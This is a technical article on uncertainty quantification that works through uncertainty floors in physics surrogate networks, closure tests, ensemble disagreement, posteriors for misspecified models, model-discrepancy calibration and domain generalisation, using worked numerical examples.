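The amount of noise also depends on which features the model receives. Two houses with the same floor area and postcode may sell for different prices because one needs a new roof. For a model that receives only area and postcode, that difference is noise, but adding the roof's condition as an input would remove some of it.

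### A floor that moves when the model changes

If the training data come from an exact calculation, they contain no noise, so any uncertainty that more data does not remove comes from the model or its training. In particle physics, for example, scattering amplitudes determine the probability of each outcome of a collision. Some are slow to compute, so physicists train networks to imitate the calculation. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues did this in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) for collisions in which two gluons produce two photons and a gluon. They had 1.1 million computed values and used 70% of them for training.

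Their networks predicted an uncertainty along with each value. For a Bayesian network, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters, they plotted two parts of this uncertainty against the size of the training set. As the training set grew, the statistical part, which reflects the spread across parameter settings, went towards zero, while the systematic part levelled off. When they added artificial noise of 5% or 2% to the training values, the systematic part levelled off near the noise level. Without added noise, it still levelled off at somewhat below 1%.

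They then kept the data fixed and changed the network. These are the median uncertainties, relative to the amplitude, that the non-Bayesian networks learned without added noise:

| Network | Learned uncertainty |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 5.0% |
| Two hidden layers | 1.0% |
| Three hidden layers | 0.56% |
| Five or six hidden layers | 0.38% |
| Three hidden layers, plus inputs that are the same for all observers | 0.098% |
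| Architecture that handles particles of one type alike | 0.019% |
| That architecture plus the same extra inputs | 0.0054% |

If a floor drops when only the model changes, it cannot be noise. A floor that stays put is much weaker evidence that it is noise. Going from five to six layers left the floor at 0.38%, so an analyst who varied only the depth might have thought the data allowed nothing lower. Building the problem's symmetries into the model then lowered the floor by a factor of 70.

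The table shows the networks' own estimates, not their measured errors. Bahl and colleagues checked the estimates by dividing each actual error by its stated uncertainty, a ratio called the pull. If the errors are Gaussian and the uncertainties are right, the pulls follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for most of the networks they came close. Where the errors are not Gaussian, *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (2026) uses a coverage test instead. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), however, reports that learned uncertainties are poorly calibrated for collisions with few outgoing particles.

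Bahl and colleagues also mention that computer scientists would call their systematic part "aleatoric". The term is fair for the added noise but misleading for the 0.38%, because a better network removed nearly all of it and the calculation contains no randomness.

### Tests with a known answer

The exact answer is usually unknown for real data, so an analyst can run a *closure test* on artificial data instead. The analyst generates noisy examples from a chosen relation, runs the complete fitting procedure on them and compares the result with that relation. Haußmann and colleagues recommend repeating this on many artificial datasets, because averaging the results reduces chance errors but does not remove bias.

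Suppose the analyst fits a straight line to each of many sets of 100 points, generated from the parabola with noise of 0.1. At x = 0.5 the fits average 0.333 and the truth is 0.25. The stated standard error is about 0.0125, so the average prediction is 6.7 standard errors from the truth. With 10,000 points per set, the standard error is a tenth as large, and the same gap is 67 standard errors. This growth is a useful sign of systematic error. If the errors were only statistical, they would shrink in step with the stated uncertainty, and the ratio would stay about the same at every sample size.

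Haußmann and colleagues also give a summary for many predicted quantities at once:

$$R_b=\mathbb{E}_k\!\left[\tfrac{1}{m}\,(\tilde y^{(k)}-\hat y)^{\top}\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\,(\tilde y^{(k)}-\hat y)\right]$$

Here $\tilde y^{(k)}$ contains the predictions for $m$ quantities from the $k$-th artificial dataset, $\hat y$ contains the true values of those quantities, and $\tilde\Sigma$ describes the stated uncertainties and their correlations. $R_b$ is the average squared error in units of the stated uncertainty. It should be close to 1, and a higher value means the stated uncertainties are too small. For the single prediction at x = 0.5 with 100 points, $R_b$ is about 45.

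A closure test is limited because the analyst chooses the true relation. If the artificial points had come from a straight line, the procedure would have passed. The test is informative only if the analyst tries relations outside the model class, and it can't reveal kinds of error that the analyst didn't think to include.

Physicists who study the proton have dealt with this weakness in stages. *Parton distribution functions* describe how a proton's momentum is shared among its quarks and gluons, and the NNPDF collaboration fits them to collision data with neural networks. *The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy* (2021) reports that the method passed its closure tests in the region that the data cover. It adds that these tests assume the error distribution of the measurements is known exactly. The tests therefore did not cover the possibility that real experiments understate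 their systematic errors.

*Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data* (2025) tests what happens when measurement errors are understated. The artificial data have the correct errors, but some of the uncertainties given to the fit are too small, as *Parton distribution functions and theory parameters* (2026) explains. The fits corrected for moderate inconsistencies. Their uncertainties were also reliable for data left out of the fit, even data strongly correlated with the inconsistent measurements. The results became distorted only when the understatement was severe and systematic errors dominated the measurements.

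Simple arithmetic makes the second condition plausible. If a measurement has a statistical error of 3 and a systematic error of 1, the total error is 3.2, and leaving out the systematic part only reduces it to 3. If the sizes are reversed, leaving out the systematic part reduces the stated error from 3.2 to 1, and the fit gives the measurement far too much weight. The result is reassuring for this method and this kind of fault, but it does not cover errors in the theory that connects the proton's structure to the measurements. The same work proposes a way to detect inconsistent measurements in real data so that physicists can deal with them before the fit.

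### A test that can show more data would help

The checks so far look for errors that remain. Young proposes testing instead whether the epistemic term (the mutual information) falls with more examples. The analyst must be able to write down the competing hypotheses and their prior probabilities. More examples never lower the epistemic term of an unidentifiable quantity, so a clear fall proves that the examples carry information about which hypothesis is true.

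The analyst simulates many datasets of a small size and many of a larger size, computes the term for each dataset, and compares the two averages. Sampling error alone could produce a small fall, so the test sets a threshold. With $M$ hypotheses, $m$ simulated datasets at each size and an accepted false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the fall must exceed

$$2\log M\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

Young tried the test on two pairs of hypotheses about random curves, with a prediction at x = 8. Each test compared datasets of 2 and 24 examples. With 8,000 simulated datasets per size and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold was 0.021 nats. The first pair, from Young's earlier simulation, differed only outside the range of the inputs, and none of ten tests rejected unidentifiability. In the second pair, the curves had a variance of 1 under one hypothesis and 4 under the other at every input, so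 the examples provided evidence about which was true. The term fell by 0.036 nats, and all ten tests rejected unidentifiability.

A rejection shows that more data would remove some of the uncertainty, but not necessarily all of it. Failing to reject is less informative, because the term may be falling too slowly to detect or may not have started to fall. With a third pair, whose curves differed in how quickly they varied, the term rose until about 12 examples and then declined, so comparing 2 and 12 examples would have missed the later improvement.

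The biggest restriction is that the test requires explicit hypotheses. Researchers have these when they train a network on simulated tasks they designed, but usually not when they train a model on real data. Young leaves open whether a weaker test would work for models trained on real data. The usual ways of computing a model's own uncertainty fail in the cases that matter here, so they can't replace the test.

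### Bias that passes for noise

Many networks, including those of Bahl and colleagues, learn a variance $s(x)$ along with each prediction $\hat f(x)$ by minimizing the average of

$$\frac{(y-\hat f(x))^2}{2s(x)}+\tfrac12\log s(x)$$

A larger variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger. To find the best value at one input, hold $\hat f$ fixed, average over the possible outcomes $y$ and set the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero. This gives

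$$s(x)=\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat f(x))^2]=\sigma^2(x)+(f(x)-\hat f(x))^2$$

The learned variance is therefore the noise plus the squared error of the prediction, and the standard formulas count all of it as aleatoric. Jiménez and colleagues give this result in their appendix, but the formula in their main text, $\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat f)^2]+\sigma^2$, counts the noise twice, because the expected squared error already includes it. The amplitude experiments by Bahl and colleagues agree with the appendix. When they added 10% noise, their network learned an uncertainty of about 10.4%, whereas the main-text formula would give more than 14%. With 0.5% noise, it learned 0.68%. The appendix formula predicts 0.69% when the 0.5% noise is combined with the 0.47% uncertainty that the same network learned without noise.

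For the straight line at x = 0.5, unlimited data would give a learned variance of 0.0100 + 0.0069 = 0.0169 and an epistemic variance of zero. A user would conclude that nothing could improve the prediction, although a curved model would remove 0.0069 of the variance. A coverage test would not reveal the mistake. The 95% interval for a new outcome runs from 0.08 to 0.59 and would contain about 96% of outcomes, because the overestimated noise widens the interval enough to offset its misplaced centre.

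Jiménez and colleagues show the same pattern with ensembles of ten networks. Their true curve oscillates rapidly at low inputs, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth at high inputs, where the noise is large. At low inputs the networks missed the oscillations, yet their noise estimates were too high and their estimates of epistemic uncertainty were low. When the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, the average bias fell from 0.147 to 0.100, so more data did help, as expected for networks that can represent the curve. But the estimated epistemic uncertainty did not track the bias, either for these ensembles or for most of the other methods they tried.

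### What disagreement in an ensemble measures

An ensemble can also understate ordinary statistical uncertainty. Its members usually start from different random parameters but learn from the same examples, so their disagreement doesn't show how the predictions would change with another sample. Jiménez and colleagues measured this by training networks on 20 separate samples with 10 random starts each. With 100 examples per sample, the variance across all these networks was 0.041, but the estimate from an ordinary ensemble was 0.007. Training each member on a random resample of the same data did not help, since the estimate was then 0.006.

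The problem is worse for systematic uncertainty. If every member of an ensemble is a straight line, they all converge on the same wrong line and their disagreement goes to zero. Young shows that disagreement can vanish even when the model class contains the ideal prediction. He trained ensembles of eight small networks on a version of the two-button machine in which button 1 lights the wrong colour 10% of the time. The true epistemic term is 0.3681 nats however long the training lasts, but the ensemble's disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

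The networks in the ensemble learned from a stream of simulated machines, half of each type. Nothing they saw revealed a machine's type, so every network learned to predict 50% for each colour. If the ensemble represented the actual uncertainty, half its networks would predict 10% for a given colour and the other half 90%, and their disagreement would be 0.3681. Good training removes this disagreement, so it makes the ensemble's estimate of the uncertainty worse.

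An ensemble's disagreement can also depend on the spread of the random starting values, which is a setting of the training program. Young takes a linear model with 60 parameters and 20 noise-free examples, which many parameter settings fit perfectly. Training changes only the combinations of parameters that the examples constrain, and the rest keep their starting values. The variance across the ensemble at a new input $x_*$ is $\alpha^2\|Px_*\|^2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting values and $Px_*$ is the part of the input that the examples leave unconstrained. If the true parameters come from a distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\|Px_*\|^2$. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the ensemble's variance even when the data stay the same, and that variance is correct only if $\alpha$ happens to equal $\tau$.

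Practical ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases, so neither gives the size of the error in a particular application. Network size also seems to matter. Jiménez and colleagues cite work by Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) in which the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks could collapse as the networks grew. Andreas Kirsch, who also studied such a collapse in 2024, suggested that a large network may already act as an ensemble internally. The effect is easiest to see in an ensemble of ensembles. If single networks vary independently around a common average, members that each average 100 networks have only a hundredth of that variance. These members nearly agree, even though we know no more about the truth than before.

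### Coverage inside and outside the training domain

Haußmann and colleagues compared four methods on a curve with one input, using training data from a limited interval. The methods were a Gaussian process, a Bayesian network, an ensemble whose members were trained to differ from one another, and a network with conformal prediction, which sets the width of its prediction intervals from errors on held-out examples. On test points inside the training interval, all four had close to the intended coverage, and their pulls had roughly the right spread.

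They then repeated the test on the full range of inputs, including points outside the interval. Coverage was clearly wrong for all four methods, and the pulls were too widely spread. This test also included points inside the interval, so it probably understates how badly the methods did outside it. The four methods also gave visibly different uncertainties outside the interval, because each relies on its own assumptions there, such as the Gaussian process's rule for how smoothly curves vary. Good coverage on held-out data is therefore evidence only about the training domain.

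### Ensembles as a warning signal

Defenders of ensembles can accept these results and still use disagreement to rank inputs, rather than to measure how much is unknown. Decent evidence supports this use. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025) report in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* that Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential regression, which estimates uncertainty with a single network, all identified places where the training amplitudes were noisy or missing. Haußmann and colleagues cut a square out of the training data in a classification example, and the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty was higher where data were scarce. Kendall and Gal's estimates were also higher on unfamiliar indoor images.

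An analyst can use disagreement this way by comparing its value at a new input with its usual range on held-out data. An unusually high value is a good reason to examine the input. A low value is much less informative, because ensemble members that share a false assumption also agree.

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This is sensible where the ensemble members have converged too closely, but it isn't always safe. In Young's linear model, a large enough spread of starting values can push the members' disagreement well above the true uncertainty.

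## Revising the model's assumptions

When the checks show that an uncertainty floor comes from the model, an analyst can change the model's assumptions. The options differ mainly in how much the analyst must already know. Enlarging the model class requires little prior knowledge, because the analyst can use data from the training domain to test whether the larger class fits better. Assuming that a relation holds in every environment requires far more, because the assumption also covers environments where nobody has collected data.

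### Enlarging the model class

For the straight line fitted to the parabola, the obvious change is to add a square term. The new class, y = a + bx + cx², contains the true relation, so the bias between 0 and 1 disappears. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the mean squared error on held-out data levels off at 0.0100 instead of 0.0156. An analyst could see this improvement without knowing that the true relation is a parabola.

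The prediction at x = 2 also becomes correct, averaging 4 with a standard error of 0.30 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 10,000. But the data do not support this prediction any better than they supported the old one. The curve that follows x² up to x = 1 and then rises to 5 at x = 2 still fits the data equally well, and if that curve were the true one, the analyst's interval of 3.94 to 4.06 would not contain the true value. The square term replaced an assumption that was false everywhere with one that is correct between 0 and 1 and, in this example, happens to be correct beyond that range.

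Adding higher powers makes the dependence on assumptions easier to see. These are approximate results for 100 examples spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Highest power of x | Average prediction at x = 0.5 (truth 0.25) | Standard error there | Average prediction at x = 2 (truth 4) | Standard error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.012 | 1.83 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 4 | 1.7 |
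| 5 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 4 | 57 |

Inside the training range, the extra terms barely worsen the predictions. At x = 2 they make the prediction useless, but such large uncertainty is appropriate for an analyst who does not know the shape of the curve. The standard error of 57 still shrinks as the data grow, however. With a million examples it would be 0.57, and the prediction would still be centred on 4, because the analyst has assumed that one polynomial describes both regions.

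More flexible functions bring different assumptions. Many neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces joined at bends. If such a network has learned the correct slope of 2 near x = 1 and has no bends further out, it predicts about 3 at x = 2. A Gaussian process with an average of zero and correlations that fade over short distances predicts about 0 there. These two models and the parabola can be practically indistinguishable between 0 and 1, and no number of examples from that range will show which of 3, 0 and 4 is correct.

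Knowledge of the subject can justify a choice of model outside the training domain. If x is the speed of a car and y its braking distance, physics gives a reason to expect a square law at higher speeds as well. Without such a reason, a larger model class can only be relied on to improve predictions inside the training domain. It is still sensible to try first, since held-out data can expose a bad choice there.

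### Inference for a model known to be false

If an analyst cannot enlarge the model class, for example because the model is an elaborate computer simulation, they can keep the model and change how the data update it. This does not require knowing what is wrong with the model.

The mildest change is *tempering*. An ordinary posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood (the probability of the data under each parameter setting). Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 0.25, four examples count as one, and the standard errors double. Reducing the weight of the data in this way restored good predictions in Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations.

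Tempering can help the analysis find the best model in its class, but it doesn't make that model true. For the straight line at x = 0.5, setting η to 0.25 raises the standard error after 10,000 examples from 0.0012 to 0.0025, which is far below the line's error of 0.083 there. For any fixed η, the posterior still concentrates on the wrong value, but more slowly.

*Generalised posteriors* replace the log-likelihood with another measure of fit. Haußmann and colleagues describe a version that chooses the distribution $q$ over parameters to minimize $L(q,\mathcal{D}) + d(q,p_0)$, where the loss $L$ measures the fit to the data and $d$ penalizes distance from the prior $p_0$. The analyst can choose both $L$ and $d$ freely, for instance using a loss that limits the influence of outliers. But according to *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025), robust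 losses of this kind mostly protect against a small share of bad data points. When the misspecification is more complicated, these posteriors also concentrate on a single parameter setting as the amount of data grows.

McLatchie and colleagues regard that collapse as a mistake. They point to the Hubble tension, in which the standard cosmological model predicts a different expansion rate for the universe than astronomers measure. More data that the model cannot explain would not make a cosmologist more confident in the model's best-fitting parameters.

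Their alternative changes one step in the definition of the posterior. The ordinary Bayesian posterior is the distribution $Q$ over parameters that minimizes

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int\log p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi)}{n}$$

where $\Pi$ is the prior and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The *predictively oriented* (PRO) posterior, in its simplest form, minimizes

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi)}{n}$$

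The two formulas differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. The Bayesian formula scores each parameter setting separately, then averages the scores under $Q$. An average can't be better than the best individual score, so with enough data nearly all the weight goes to the best setting. The PRO formula scores the averaged prediction, and a mixture can predict better than any of its members.

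The fair coin with two false hypotheses, a 40% and a 60% chance of heads, shows the effect. Each hypothesis has an expected log score of −0.714 per toss, so which one the Bayesian posterior favours depends only on chance. The PRO posterior is instead based on the score of the combined prediction, which is a 0.4 + 0.2w probability of heads when the 60% hypothesis has weight w. The expected score is highest, at −0.693, when w = ½. As the tosses accumulate, w approaches ½ and the forecast approaches 50%, the correct probability.

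The weight on a parameter setting now reflects the share of the data that the setting describes best, as McLatchie and colleagues put it. It is no longer the probability that the setting is true, so a 60% chance of heads can have a weight of one half even though 60% is certainly not the true chance.

The spread also depends on the kind of misspecification. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the hypotheses are still 40% and 60%. No mixture can predict more than 60% heads, so the best choice is w = 1. The PRO posterior then concentrates on a false hypothesis, just as the Bayesian one does. McLatchie and colleagues call a model "trivially misspecified" when no average improves on its best single member, but the error need not be small.

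McLatchie and colleagues' strongest guarantees apply when some mixture of the models reproduces the true distribution exactly, which they call *convex recovery*. One of their examples is a regression in which a coefficient is +2 for a random half of the observations and −2 for the rest. A posterior that settles on one value cannot represent both halves, but a PRO posterior can keep weight near both values. They prove that, under convex recovery and some technical conditions, the PRO posterior's predictions approach the truth and have the right coverage in the limit. If mixing helps but no mixture is exactly right, the PRO posterior still predicts better than the ordinary and generalised posteriors, but they say it will generally not be calibrated.

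They also applied the methods to 5,988 golf putts, using a standard logistic curve to relate success to distance from the hole. The Bayesian posterior concentrated around one curve, but the PRO posterior did not.

All of these results apply only to new data from the same distribution as the old data, so they guarantee nothing at x = 2 in the parabola example. Even between 0 and 1, a PRO posterior over straight lines can widen the forecast but cannot make its mean follow the curve, because the average of any collection of straight lines is a straight line.

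The method also has practical drawbacks. It has no simple rule for updating the posterior when a new observation arrives, and even for simple models the posterior has no explicit formula. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem with an approximation whose density a computer can evaluate at any point. A PRO posterior is a good choice when the analyst wants forecasts inside the training domain and suspects that different parts of the data follow different settings of the model, but it is poorly suited to finding the true value of a physical constant.

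### Adding a term for the model's error

Someone who does want the physical constant can add the model's error to the analysis as an unknown in its own right. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the standard method in 2001. They write each observation $z_i$ as

$$z_i = f(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f$ is the simulator, $\theta$ its parameters, $\varepsilon_i$ the measurement noise and $\delta$ the *model discrepancy*. The discrepancy is the gap between reality and the simulator's output when the parameters have their true values. Since its shape is unknown, Kennedy and O'Hagan give it a Gaussian process prior with mean zero.

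Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tested the idea on a problem simple enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work y. In theory y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency and has a true value of 0.65. Friction wastes some of the effort, so the work actually done is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The analyst knows the theory and has noisy measurements, but does not know the formula for the losses.

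#### Without the term

The usual approach is to ignore friction and fit a straight line through the origin. In slides on the same machine, O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives these estimates of β, with their standard deviations in brackets:

| Range of effort | 11 observations | 31 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 (0) |
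| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 (0) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.529 (0.011) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 (0) |

With effort between 0.1 and 4, the true value lies 3 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and 6.6 after 91. In the lowest range of effort, 31 observations happen to give almost the right answer, but the estimate moves away from it as more data are added. The value the estimate converges to also depends on the range, because friction matters more at higher effort.

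O'Hagan's second example shows how large an error this can cause in a quantity of practical interest. An object sits in a hot medium, warms up, and then cools as the medium cools. A simplified simulator fitted to 91 early observations estimates the peak temperature at 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the true peak is 12.2.

#### With a vague term

O'Hagan reports that with a discrepancy term that has a vague prior, the posterior for β becomes much broader and no longer gets worse as the data grow, but still misses the true value of 0.65. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, quote estimates from the 2014 work of 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. These come from a separate analysis, so they are not directly comparable with the table, but the vague term does not bring the estimate closer to the true value.

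The reason is that the data constrain only the sum of βx and δ(x). For any β at all, there is an error that makes the sum match reality perfectly:

| Effort | Actual work | Error needed if β = 0.65 | Error needed if β = 0.535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.084 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.112 |
| 3 | 1.696 | −0.254 | +0.091 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | +0.027 |

Unlimited measurements would determine the second column exactly but still leave β unidentifiable. Only the prior can favour one pair over the other. A prior centred on zero that gives smooth errors higher probability will tend to favour the last column, whose errors are small and nearly constant. If the error were constant, the best-fitting slope for effort between 0.2 and 4 would be about 0.535, the same as the reported estimate.

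The vague term does correct predictions within the range of the data. O'Hagan finds that predictions at an effort of 1.5 are good and improve with more observations, because only the sum of the simulator's output and the error term matters there. Beyond the data, the error term returns to zero, so the prediction comes from the simulator alone. With β at 0.535, the prediction is 3.21 at an effort of 6, where the truth is 3.00, and 10.7 at an effort of 20, where the truth is 6.5. More observations between 0 and 4 do not correct this.

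#### With real knowledge about the error

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added to the prior what an engineer might know about friction. The error is zero at zero effort, and its slope there is also zero, meaning that losses are negligible for very small efforts. The error becomes more negative as effort grows, which they imposed by requiring a negative slope at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. With this prior, the estimates that Li and Xiong quote are 0.641 and 0.638, close to 0.65.

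The condition that the error has zero slope at the origin determines β. The slope of the actual curve at any point equals β plus the slope of the error, so under this condition β must equal the slope of the actual curve at the origin, which can be estimated from measurements at small efforts. The pair with β = 0.535 violates the condition, since its error would have to start with a slope of 0.115.

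The improvement therefore comes from information about friction that was not in the measurements. If that information were wrong, the estimate would be wrong too, even though the fit to the data might look just as good. O'Hagan adds that extrapolation is even harder, because it requires good knowledge of the error outside the range of the data as well as inside it.

#### Other ways to separate the error from the parameter

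Several researchers have tried to make the parameter identifiable with less detailed knowledge. *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) requires the error to be orthogonal to the gradient of the simulator. For the machine, the gradient of βx with respect to β is x, so the simplest version of the condition is ∫x·δ(x)dx = 0. This determines β, and the posterior can become narrower. But it is also the condition for the best least-squares fit, which gives about 0.566 here instead of the physical efficiency of 0.65. The fitted value is fine if β is a tuning parameter, whose only purpose is to make the simulator fit.

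Li and Xiong instead ask the analyst for the average error over some range. Assuming an average of zero over the whole range gives β = 0.574. Assuming this only for efforts up to 1, where friction matters less, gives 0.628. The same approach works less well for a falling ball, where the simulator ignores air resistance and the true gravitational acceleration is set to 10. Least squares gives 7.41, while assuming zero average error gives 7.76 over the whole fall and 8.94 over the first half. In both examples, some value of the average error gives exactly the right answer, but Li and Xiong could find that value only because they already knew the answer. Their method requires less exact knowledge than the 2014 prior did, but it gives a rougher estimate.

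Information from related cases can also reduce uncertainty. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) and its companion study, *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022), use the Windkessel model, which describes blood flow through the arteries with a resistance and a compliance (the elasticity of the vessel walls). In the first study, leaving out the error term gave biased and overconfident values for both. With a separate error term for each person, the posteriors covered the true values, though some were very wide. In the second study, sharing information about the error across people reduced the uncertainty by about a third for resistance and almost a half for compliance. Sharing is safe when the errors are very similar from person to person, as they were in that simulation.

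The review *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding an error term when the differences between the data and the fitted model form a smooth or correlated pattern. Such a pattern is good evidence that the model is missing something. Finding no pattern is weaker evidence that the model is complete. O'Hagan notes that even for the simple machine, it takes a lot of data to see that the true relation curves. An analyst who already knows of a missing effect, such as friction, has good reason to include the error term before the effect shows up in the data.

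### Assuming that a relation holds everywhere

An error term describes how the model fails under the conditions the training data cover. To predict under new conditions, an analyst must also assume that something stays the same. One approach is to collect training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, and look for a relation that holds in all of them, in the hope that it will also hold in a new one.

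Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated the idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with images of coloured digits. The shape of a digit predicts its label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test environment. If a classifier could use only one of these cues, it would learn to use colour from ordinary training on the pooled data, where colour is right 85% of the time. The classifier would then be right only 10% of the time in the test environment, whereas one that used shape would still be right 75% of the time.

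Their method penalizes a classifier if the best final decision rule for its features differs between environments. This penalizes the use of colour, whose reliability changes from 80% to 90%, but not the use of shape. Other methods match the distribution of features across environments, or minimize the error in the worst environment instead of the average error.

The method works only if the misleading cue's reliability differs between the training environments. If colour had been right 85% of the time in both, the penalty would have had no effect on it, and the classifier would have failed in the test environment as before. A strict penalty would also discard a cue whose reliability varies slightly between hospitals, even if the cue is useful in every hospital that will use the model. The data can show that a relation varies across the training environments, but not that it will hold in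 a new one. This fits the impossibility results of Ben-David and colleagues, since the method assumes invariance in place of the missing target labels.

Such methods have had disappointing results in practice. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them with ordinary training on seven image datasets. They trained each method on all but one of a dataset's environments and tested it on the one left out. When all methods used the same kind of network and equal effort went into choosing their settings, none clearly beat ordinary training on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without data from the test environment, which a real user would not have.

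Scores on these datasets have since risen, but that alone does not show that the invariance methods work. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the progress came from pretraining on huge collections of images. They split the test images by how well the pretrained network already matched them with their labels. Recent methods did very well on the images it matched well, but every method they tested struggled on the others. This suggests that much of the gain came from a broader training domain rather than from finding relations that hold everywhere.

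Ordinary training on the pooled data is the right baseline, and an invariance method needs to beat it in environments that were not used for training or for choosing settings. The invariance assumption is most credible when it comes from knowledge of the mechanism, for example that a tumour's appearance depends on the disease, while the ink on the slide depends on the hospital.

### When insensitivity hides the uncertainty

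When a model gives the same answer in every available environment, its uncertainty can look smaller than it is. In *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, Ghosh and Nachman (2021) found this in particle physics, where the environments are different simulators.

The classifier picks out jets (narrow sprays of particles) from W bosons among the much more common jets from quarks and gluons. No one can calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that reach a detector, so simulators such as Pythia and Herwig use different approximate models. Physicists often run a classifier on simulated jets from both and treat the difference between the results as the uncertainty.

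Adversarial training can reduce that difference. A second network is trained to identify which simulator produced a jet from the classifier's output, and the classifier is trained to prevent this while still recognising W bosons. Ghosh and Nachman measured how well the classifier rejects ordinary jets when it keeps 10% of the W jets. This rejection differed between Pythia and Herwig by about 40% before adversarial training and about 20% afterwards, but the training made the classifier somewhat worse.

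Ghosh and Nachman also had a third simulator, Sherpa, which they had left out of the training. The gap between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same before and after. The classifier had become less sensitive to the particular way Pythia and Herwig differ, but no less sensitive to the other ways a simulator can differ from nature. A physicist with only Pythia and Herwig would conclude that the uncertainty had halved, when the training had mainly made the gap between those two a less reliable measure of it.

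Ghosh and Nachman found the same pattern in a second task, separating collisions that produce a single top quark from a common background. Here the uncertainty comes from a calculation that physicists carry out as a series and cut off after a few terms. The result depends on an arbitrary scale, and physicists estimate the effect of the missing terms by doubling and halving that scale. Ghosh and Nachman stopped at the first term so that they could compare this estimate with a calculation that included the next one. Adversarial training at least halved the classifier's sensitivity to the scale, but the gap to the better calculation stayed about the same or grew, and the classifier rejected only about half as much background as before.

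Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve the problem, because some other variation would always be left out. Ghosh and Nachman accept training away a model's sensitivity to an uncertainty when physicists have broken that uncertainty down into its basic components, each with a clear statistical meaning. Insensitivity to a component is then a real gain. Ghosh and Nachman advise against the technique for a theory uncertainty until physicists have a complete list of its components.

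*Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) proposes a way to build such a list for calculations cut off after a few terms. It represents each independent source of theory uncertainty by a parameter with a true but unknown value. Predictions that share a source share its parameter, so their errors rise and fall together. This matters when physicists measure one quantity and use a theoretical ratio to predict another, because the errors cancel in the ratio only if they are strongly correlated. The proposal could help with the top-quark example, where the missing terms belong to a known series. It does not cover the difference between Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa, because no such series describes how quarks and gluons turn into the particles a detector records.

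## Collecting information of a different kind

When nobody knows enough to choose better assumptions, an analyst has to collect data that the training domain does not supply. Such data can come from conditions missing from that domain, a different outcome measure, an experiment or a second instrument. They usually cost more per example than existing data, so it helps to know how much one example is worth.

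### The value of one well-chosen observation

Young calculates this for the version of the two-button machine in which button 1 lights the wrong colour on 10% of presses. The uncertainty about the next colour is 0.693 nats. Someone who knew the usual colour would still have 0.325 nats of uncertainty because of the errors, so the epistemic term is the difference, 0.368 nats.

Presses of button 0 never lower this term, but presses of button 1 lower it quickly. Young proves that after k presses at most Bᵏ nats remain, where B = 2√(ε(1 − ε)) and ε is the error rate. B is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much the two hypotheses overlap in what they predict. It is 1 if they predict exactly the same outcomes and 0 if a single observation always tells them apart. With ε = 0.1, B is 0.6. A direct calculation shows that the true value is well below this bound:

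| Presses of button 1 | Young's upper bound (nats) | Epistemic term (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0008 |

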